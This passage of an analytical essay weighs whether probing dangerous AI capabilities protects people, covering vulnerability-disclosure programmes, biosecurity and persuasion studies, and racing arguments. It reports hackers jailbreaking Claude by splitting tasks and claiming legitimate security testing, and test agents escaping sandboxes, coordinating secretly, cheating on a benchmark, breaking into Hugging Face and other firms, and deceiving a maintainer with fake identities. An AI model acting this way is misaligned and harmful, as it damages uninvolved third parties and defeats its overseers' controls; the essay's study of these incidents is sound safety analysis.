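Finally, a hostile actor can use the careful actor's product. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The hackers split the work into small steps that looked harmless on their own and told Claude that it was testing security for a legitimate company. Claude carried out 80–90% of the operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*.

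These hackers did not have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, because Anthropic had already built the capability and sold access to it. Anthropic could fairly reply that they might otherwise have used another company's model, and that it could detect them and close their accounts only because they were using its service. The campaign is also stronger evidence against building and selling capable models than against testing them. But it shows that a careful actor and its rivals can have the same capability at the same time.

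### The overhang argument

Some people accept that exploration speeds up progress and defend it anyway. They argue that if researchers leave an overhang (ability that existing AI systems could already provide but that nobody has drawn out yet), people will underestimate AI for longer, and then someone may release several years' worth of progress at once. Exploring now would spread the change over a longer period and give society more warning.

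Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training on people's ratings that helped turn language models into useful chatbots. When critics blamed the method for speeding up the industry, he replied that other people would have used it anyway, and that avoiding it would have led to slower progress at first but "faster and more abrupt change later".

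Conjecture answered that closing an overhang is the same as discovering a capability. Nobody knows in advance which abilities are safe to draw out of which model, so drawing them all out as soon as possible is reckless. Conjecture also argued that progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so a small push now has large effects later.

The point about exponentials is weaker than it looks. Suppose capability doubles every year. A discovery that raises it by 10% today brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, about 50 days. A small discovery would bring a dangerous system much closer only if it also sped up later progress, for instance by attracting investors. That has certainly happened in AI, but the claim needs separate evidence.

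In a reply to Conjecture, Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the end point forward by only roughly half a year. Investment, chip production and the training of new researchers all take time and would not speed up as much. Slower progress later would make up the other half.

He also thought that later time was worth more, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and more people would take the risk seriously. If a year near the end is worth two years now, the half year gained later makes up for the year lost. If it is worth only one and a half, the speed-up causes a net loss equivalent to a quarter of a year now.

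Both numbers were guesses, and Christiano did not use them to defend further acceleration. He thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the release of GPT-3 in 2020, though less harmful than people who ignored overhangs believed. Conjecture put the turning point around GPT-2, a year earlier. By 2023, both sides thought speeding up AI was probably bad, and they differed mainly on how bad.

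The overhang argument is strongest for testing open-weight models. Their hidden abilities are already on thousands of computers, where anyone with the right method could find them, so a careful tester who finds them first can at least warn people. The argument is weaker for a closed model, because its developer can keep others from using an unexplored ability as long as the model stays secure. It hardly supports training a stronger model, since that adds new abilities that somebody then has to find.

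### Whether rivals can be stopped or persuaded

Under Premise 1, the rival's behaviour is fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is not, at least between countries racing to build AI that matches the best human experts at every mental task. Supporters of racing see the situation as another prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view with invented payoffs. They then lower the payoff when both sides race, because haste makes catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone, because a small lead might not let the winner dominate anyone and a rival could steal or sabotage the winning system.

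| Your payoff | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4, corrected to 3 | 2, corrected to 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, the one that works best whatever the other side does. This is true only if a dominant strategy must be strictly better in every case. With the corrected numbers, racing is still better than holding back if the other side races, and no worse if it holds back, so the table alone gives neither side a reason to stop.

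The stronger part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case is that your choice affects the other side's. Let a be the chance that the other side races if you race, and b the chance that it races if you hold back. With the corrected payoffs, racing is worth 3 − 2a on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3b, so holding back is better when b is less than two-thirds of a. If the other side is 90% likely to race when you race, holding back is better only if it lowers that chance below 60%. With the original payoffs, the chance would have to fall below about 27%. The exact numbers mean little, as they warn, but anyone who relies on premise 1 still has to ask how much a rival would respond to restraint.

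They think it would respond a lot, partly because they saw no full race in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies gave away many of their best models. They also cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no evidence in China's public statements or known investments that it was racing. These observations are now more than a year old, and secret projects are hard to detect.

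Countries could also threaten a rival that pressed ahead. Under a proposal called "mutual assured AI malfunction", any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect others to sabotage the project, first with covert operations and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but are unsure whether it is wise. If AI projects became hard to hack, missiles might be the only threat left. A government might also bomb a data centre by mistake. As chips and training methods improve, developers might eventually be able to build dangerous systems without large data centres to target.

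They prefer safety agreements backed by inspections and by penalties such as economic sanctions, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union managed to cooperate during the Cold War. They do not estimate how likely such agreements are. They also take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless, because they do not think any country is in that situation.

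This is a good reply to a government that wants to build faster, but it helps less with open-weight models. Z.ai or Moonshot might stop releasing strong hacking models if China and the United States both required it. Until then, an AI evaluator that declines to run a test gives neither company any reason to change its plans.

### The race against Germany

The scientists who began the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, believed premise 1. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a powerful new bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. Premise 2 was clearly true, since many of the scientists were refugees from the Nazis and had good reason to fear what Hitler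 would do with such a bomb.

By the middle of 1942, premise 1 was false. The German army had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and research continued only on a small scale. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The project's scientists kept racing to build a bomb before Germany did. The Americans had no good evidence of how small the German effort was until November 1944, more than two years later, when an intelligence mission found German research papers in Strasbourg.

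Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined Los Alamos early in 1944 because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Germany from using a bomb. He left after learning late that year that Germany had no serious bomb project. He is often described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat later wrote that most of the colleagues he asked had stayed because they were curious, as scientists, whether the bomb would work. Others hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If he remembered correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as the project's rival before its scientists knew that Germany no longer was.

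The project also helped that new rival, the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. The Soviet Union would probably still have built a bomb without him, but later.

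Starting the atomic bomb project was reasonable in 1939, because people could not know what German laboratories were doing, and wrongly assuming that Germany was not building a bomb could have been catastrophic. By the end of 1944, that reason no longer applied. Los Alamos tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

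## Whether finding a capability first protects anyone

The United States had the atomic bomb four years before any rival, but it had no reliable way to stop an atomic bomb from destroying a city. It could only threaten to retaliate. Premise 3 holds only if exploration gives protection that no safer route gives, so finding a capability first is not enough. How much protection exploration gives depends on what defenders can do with the finding.

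### When disclosure helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing AI research prevents more misuse than it causes. Publication helps attackers only if they would not have gained the knowledge otherwise. Criminals who already exploit a software flaw learn nothing when a researcher describes it, but the software's maker may learn a great deal. Attackers also need the skill and equipment to use what they read. Defenders need a remedy, or the resources to look for one, and then a way to get it to everyone at risk.

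Independent discovery can make a disclosure less useful to defenders too. If they were about to find the flaw themselves, the researcher has only saved them some time.

Shevlane and Dafoe compared disclosure in software with disclosure in hardware, biology and nuclear physics. Patches spread much faster than vaccines, so disclosing software flaws often favours defenders. Repairing hardware may mean replacing a part in every machine, and nuclear weapons have no comparable remedy.

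"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" warns AI researchers not to assume that computer security's disclosure practices would suit their own field. Some misuses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, such as readers' trust in a message that seems to come from another person. These weaknesses are slow and expensive to fix, and sometimes nobody knows how.

The theory is about publishing, but a careful actor can also share a finding only with chosen defenders. This keeps the finding from attackers for a while, but it also leaves out all other defenders.

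### Giving hacking models to defenders first

From April 2026, Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations that make or run important software access to Claude Mythos Preview. By 22 May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity.

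Mozilla's experience is the best evidence from the programme for premise 3. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older and less dangerous model. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference. Mozilla could act on what it found because it employs people to fix Firefox and can send the fixes to users automatically.

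Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows before publishing details, and that it had probably missed some patches that maintainers hadn't announced. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down, and it admitted that it was adding work to an overloaded system.

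Anthropic wrote that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. The true average is probably longer. The programme was only about six weeks old, so if the figure covers only finished repairs, it leaves out any that take longer than that.

Anthropic (2026) gave newer figures, for 2 November, on its disclosure dashboard. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review. They had patched 629 flaws, about 12% of those reported. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and the dashboard does not show how many have.

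Finding some of the confirmed flaws helped nobody. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that its "true positive rate" counts flaws that someone else had already reported and real flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

Independent counts are less favorable. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the project since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 entries in the main public catalogue of flaws, about 0.5% of this year's total, and counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. That is compatible with the 629 patches on the dashboard, because the ledger covers only part of what Anthropic has found, but outsiders can check only the 217. Two months earlier, VulnCheck's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity,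 2026) counted 202 fixes in the ledger.

Some maintainers also doubt the quality of the reports. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program used by a huge number of devices. He had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, curl had rejected 19, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed nine. VulnCheck attributes this result to Anthropic's new automatic scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers. The result therefore does not directly contradict the 94% that outside firms confirmed, but it shows how much checking those firms had been doing.

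VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but attackers may also have used so few because defenders repaired the flaws in time. To find out, someone would have to compare these flaws with similar ones that nobody repaired early.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. It admits more people than Anthropic's programme did at first, and gives them different models depending on how much OpenAI trusts them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) describes three levels. Anyone could use the standard GPT-5.5, verified defenders got a version with fewer restrictions, and the most permissive version was for work such as authorised practice attacks.

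OpenAI's numbers are much bigger than Anthropic's but harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanner had examined 30,000 codebases by June, and that software had automatically marked more than 500,000 findings as fixed. That total does not show how many findings were serious or how many a person had checked.

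Trail of Bits, a security company, reported a smaller count from Patch the Planet, a part of OpenAI's Daybreak in which paid researchers help open-source maintainers. In the first week, it counted 51 issues in 19 projects and 19 fixes (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in the programme, so it is closer to it than VulnCheck is to Anthropic's.

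| Programme and date | Who counted | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 150, spring | Mozilla, as reported by Anthropic | 271 found | 271 |
| Serious open-source flaws, May | Anthropic | 530 reported | 75 |
| All open-source flaws, November | Anthropic | 5,087 reported | 629 |
| Anthropic's public ledger, November | VulnCheck | 7,349 listed | 217 |
| OpenAI's scanner, March to June | OpenAI's software | not given | over 500,000 |
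| Patch the Planet, first week | Trail of Bits | 51 found | 19 |

The rows measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the two companies. They do suggest that defenders benefit most when they can repair their own code. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. That model was already on public sale, so the customers did not need the restricted one. They made many times more patches than Anthropic's open-source project.

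The evidence from software therefore only partly supports Premise 3. Mythos Preview found flaws in Firefox that an older model had apparently missed. But most open-source projects were short of people to check and repair flaws, and a model that finds more flaws does not help with that. Seven months after the programme began, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The longest recent estimates of the open-weight lag in hacking are also about seven months.

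Both companies have started to pay for repairs. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI has promised $1 billion to support defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

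Until maintainers fix the flaws Anthropic has found, its records of them are a hazard, because a thief who copied them would not need a hacking model to find flaws to attack. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings but had passed only 1,862 on to maintainers, partly for lack of staff.

### Who else finds the flaws, and who gets the help

Different defenders often find the same flaws. Calif, a security company, used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites depend on. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that Wiz, another security company, found it independently. Over two months, before anyone published the details, PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites.

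This disclosure was well run. Wiz's discovery suggests that it was needed, because an attacker might have found the flaw just as easily. The discovery also suggests that PHP's maintainers would have heard about the flaw without OpenAI, though exploration probably gained them some time and help.

VulnCheck's figures also support this. Anthropic's ledger marked two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding and repairing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, though better record-keeping may explain part of such a sudden jump.

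Himanshu Anand, a security researcher quoted by The Hacker News, thinks independent discovery has made it pointless to keep a bug secret for the usual 90 days. He described ten unrelated researchers finding the same bug within six weeks, and AI turning a published patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. If that became normal, a careful actor would have to help defenders install patches almost immediately.

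Big companies can patch software flaws more easily than small ones. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its Glasswing programme in June, but Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told IT Brew (*Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*) that patching was still the bottleneck, especially for operators of critical infrastructure. She called it an open question how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit, and asked whether AI companies should decide who gets in.

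Admitting more defenders makes it easier for an attacker to join them. Max Justicz, who runs engineering at a robotics company and looks for security flaws as a hobby, joined the lower tier of Daybreak by uploading a photo of his driving licence. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that GPT-5.6 Sol then took two hours to find a flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported the flaw and the maintainers patched it, but an attacker who joined the same way might have kept it secret. Justicz believes OpenAI has since made the lower tier worse at finding flaws. That would protect against impostors but also leave honest defenders with a weaker tool.

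One round of repairs doesn't remove every flaw, either. After Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws, OpenAI used a newer model to find 81 more in Firefox that it described as novel. Some may have come from code written in the meantime, but others were probably there all along, and a stronger model may find more next year.

### Toxic molecules and DNA orders

A discovery in chemistry or biology is usually harder to turn into a defence. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at a small American drug-discovery company. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, researchers took the company's software for proposing possible medicines and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. In under six hours it listed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers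 did not make any of them, so nobody knows how accurate those predictions were.

The list gave defenders little to act on. Doctors cannot prepare antidotes to thousands of hypothetical poisons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not a list names it. The experiment served as a warning, mainly to other drug designers who had never thought about misuse. Keeping the list private protected the data, but anyone who reads about the experiment still learns the idea.

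Three years later, a team led by Microsoft found a fixable weakness in the software that companies making DNA to order use to check orders for anything dangerous. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

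Before publishing in *Science* in October 2025, the researchers spent months working with biosecurity experts and makers of screening software to fix the software. The improved version caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins that seemed most likely to work. The team also arranged tiered access to its sensitive data and methods through an international biosecurity non-profit, which holds them and checks who is asking, and why, before sharing anything.

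The experiment does well by Shevlane and Dafoe's standards. AI tools for designing proteins were already available, so attackers could have found the weakness themselves. Although the danger was biological, it could be addressed in software, and because only a few organisations make screening software, a few updates could protect many DNA companies. A safer method would probably not have worked as well, because it is hard to repair screening software without finding out what gets past it. The main gap in the protection is that an update does nothing at a company that does not screen its orders, which was also true before the experiment.

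### A reassuring trial of novices

Exploration can also protect people by showing that a feared capability is missing, so they can prepare for something else. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested one such fear in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them real laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. A random half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

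Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%).

This is good news, particularly because OpenAI's altered gpt-oss had outscored human experts on written questions about biological threats. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that such scores can greatly overstate what a beginner can do in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty is in handling cells and equipment. The trial also carried little risk, since nobody had to make a dangerous virus, so it easily satisfies premise 4.

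But a difference of one person leaves a lot of uncertainty. A rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio, calculated from these counts, runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so AI help might have cut a novice's chance of finishing by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. It recommends deciding in advance the smallest effect that would be dangerous, such as a fivefold uplift, and recruiting enough people to detect it. The trial is fairly strong evidence against a fivefold uplift but weak evidence against a doubling.

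The results for individual tasks are a little less reassuring than the overall result. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial took place in the summer of 2025, so it does not contradict developers who can no longer rule out that their newer models could seriously help with a biological attack. It also did not test trained biologists, who might gain more from AI because they already have the manual skills. A reassuring result goes out of date faster than a worrying one, because the next model might be able to do what the last one could not.

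### Persuasion has no patch

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford published a much more worrying result. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

It is hard to see who could fix people's vulnerability to AI persuasion. The public can't be patched like software, and people need to stay open to persuasion so they can learn from good arguments. Labelling AI-written messages is the obvious defence, but it may not help much. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed policy messages to about 1,600 Americans. The labels changed who people thought had written the messages but did not make the messages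 less persuasive.

Checking facts is another possible defence. In an earlier study of political persuasion (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Developers could therefore train models to be accurate and refuse to sell ones tuned for persuasion. But anyone could still tune an open-weight model to persuade, and an accurate message can mislead by leaving things out.

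The study probably did not help manipulators much. Advertisers and political campaigns constantly test which messages work, so they would soon have noticed that AI raises more money. Governments and voters may have learned more from it, because a campaign that made the same discovery would have had good reason to keep it secret. Lawmakers could use the result to justify rules on automated campaigning or on AI that asks for money.

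But those rules would take years, and no defence has yet followed that compares with the repair of the DNA screening software. The study was still worth doing because its risk was low and the capability already existed. The study would be a poor reason to train an even more persuasive model to see how persuasive AI can get.

### The rock climber who asks for chalk

Even safety work that succeeds might do harm in the long run. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is four feet up, wants a better grip, and is certain to fall. With the chalk, she will climb higher before she falls and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be better to refuse.

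Their argument about AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning something like an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be. The third is that safety measures postpone the failure while AI keeps improving, so they should make us expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails. The fourth is that we should not do something if we expect it to make things worse. If all four are true, we should not make AI safer.

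The argument does not apply to most precautions. Sterilising scalpels, for example, does not lead surgeons to build more dangerous ones. Cappelen and colleagues think AI is different because each safety measure lets developers go on to build a more powerful system. They present the conclusion as a puzzle and invite readers who dislike it to say which premise is false.

An optimist can argue that failure is not certain because safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people, and because each step toward perfection is harder than the last, while destruction does not require such precision. They add that even if AI helped with safety, a brief period in which the danger got ahead could be enough for a disaster.

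Their doubts are reasonable, but a safety measure can be worthwhile without being perfect. If the harm from a failure doubles every year, delaying the failure by three years makes it eight times as bad. A measure that risks such a delay would still reduce the expected harm if it had a better than seven in eight chance of preventing the failure altogether. The required chance is high, and it rises the longer AI keeps improving. Whether the measure is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely it is to prevent the failure for good, a possibility that is ruled out from the start if failure is assumed to be certain.

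Another reply is that a serious first accident might teach people enough to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This assumes that the climber behaves the same way each time, but the reply depends on people changing their behavior after an accident. They admit that they have no decisive argument against the view that a bad enough first accident would end all climbing.

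Learning from accidents can also support Cappelen and colleagues' argument. OpenAI tightened its rules and paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. No model could yet do much worse, so an early failure may have been better than a late one. But nobody can count on an early failure being small, and this one harmed a company that had not agreed to take part.

They consider two more replies of this kind. The first is that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. They regard this as a gamble, because AI could produce new horrors as easily as new cures. The second is that, if a final catastrophe is coming anyway, we should at least prevent the smaller ones before it. They accept that this can be right, but warn that if AI looks safe, it may attract more investment and the final catastrophe may come sooner.

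The reply that matters most for premise 3 is mitigation, which means reducing the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues expect mitigation to be difficult with very powerful AI, since no one can undo a death. But they don't object to ordinary measures such as developing antiviral drugs, unless those encourage faster AI development. They also accept that fixing handles to the rock could be a great idea, because although the handles would help the climber get higher, she could also grab them as she fell.

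Fixing security flaws in Firefox and improving DNA screening are ordinary mitigations. They protect people whichever model an attacker uses, and they do not make AI more powerful. Safeguards on a model are different because they can give its developer a reason to sell it. Anthropic wrote in May that it would release models as capable as Mythos Preview to the public once it had developed much stronger safeguards.

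A good result on a test for dangerous capabilities encourages a company to keep going, as when the worst-case test of gpt-oss contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. A test with a bad result would be an exception to the premise that safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails, but only if the result made the company stop.

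## Harm done by the tests themselves

A test for dangerous capabilities can hurt people whatever its result. In 2026, tests of hacking ability run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reached people or organisations that had no part in them. These incidents are the best evidence so far on premise 4, which holds that exploration risks less harm than it prevents.

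### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The agents (copies of a model, each given a task) were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July some of them left the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find answers to the test. One model, which OpenAI never meant to release, caused most of the trouble.

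OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to establish what the agents had done and why. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents refused, and one wrote in its reasoning that the others' behaviour was "clearly unethical".

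OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained some internal data and credentials, and copied private test material into a public dataset. They broke into one other outside service, but OpenAI's customers lost nothing.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, and it had already told law enforcement. It did not know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and went public on 21 July.

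OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call said there was no need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders handling the outage did not understand that the agents had been communicating with one another. OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again.

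The agents also spoiled the test. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on all of ExploitGym's tasks, according to Greenblatt's (2026) separate summary of the investigation. They then spent days trying to satisfy a scoring rule that OpenAI's version of the test did not use, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Scores obtained by cheating are weak evidence of hacking skill, which OpenAI was trying to measure. The break-in was better evidence of what the agents could do, but it harmed Hugging Face.

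### Break-ins during tests at Irregular

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into real systems, at three organisations in all. All six involved tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for several developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular.

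In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials and several hundred rows of data, and in one of those runs it deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. The third, an internal research model, broke into another company's application and stopped after identifying the target as real.

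The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had detected anything.

In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth case, which its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible by putting its target out of reach. It tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the test prevented it. It then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic found this in August. It has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

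Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept describing the real internet as part of the exercise. By September it thought it had trusted those descriptions too much. Staff had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

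Closing the open connection solves the problem if that was the only fault. But if the model tends to explain away signs that it is harming someone, a different mistake in another test could have the same result.

OpenAI's models also broke into a real website during a test at Irregular, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models had been given internet access by mistake, and the website had the same name as a fictional company in the test. The Opus 4.7 case is so similar that it may have involved the same website, but neither developer named the site.

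Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the hack to a configuration error. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the outside tester as Irregular. One of her unnamed sources said the model had changed the other company's internal systems. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called Meta's statement "very brief and vague". Meta disclosed too little for outsiders to judge how long the break-in went unnoticed or whether Meta has fixed the cause.

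Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again during tests run by Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google confirmed this some time after the other developers disclosed their own cases.

The four developers in the Irregular cases shared a tester, and several of the errors were alike, so the cases should not count as nine separate failures by careful companies. A single fix at Irregular might have prevented most of them. Hiring an outside tester usually makes results more trustworthy, but here it also meant that one company's mistakes could expose outsiders to four developers' models.

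### AISI's test in July

In late July, AISI ran a challenge on its simulated networks 122 times across seven models to compare an existing network with a new one. It deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the worst sequence, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do. AISI has found no resulting harm to anyone, though the agents deceived real people and broke the rules of GitHub, the platform that hosted the project.

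The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nobody had built monitoring for the test itself. AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success had sometimes been narrow and had rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

| Test | Outsiders reached | Unnoticed by the tester for | Known damage |
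|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face and one other service | About 8 days after the break-in began | Code, credentials and some internal data taken |
| Anthropic at Irregular, January to July | Four organisations, plus other systems that ran a malicious package | Up to 7 months | User data downloaded, an account deleted |
| OpenAI at Irregular, disclosed August | One website | Unclear | Unclear |
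| AISI, July | An open-source project and people connected with it | Up to 3 days | None found |
| Meta at Irregular, disclosed August | One company | Unclear | Changes to its systems, by one unnamed account |
| Google at Irregular, May | Three companies | Unclear | Unclear |

### Why nobody knows how often tests go wrong

AISI is the only tester to have given a rate for one defined test. Agents misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely by model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Because a different mixture of models would have given a different overall rate, the 8% figure is not a reliable estimate of the general chance that a hacking test will reach outsiders.

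The runs were not independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run made other bad runs more likely. In some runs, AISI had set the task up wrongly, so that it looked impossible to the agent without breaking the rules. Every agent also had open internet access, which most tests are not supposed to provide.

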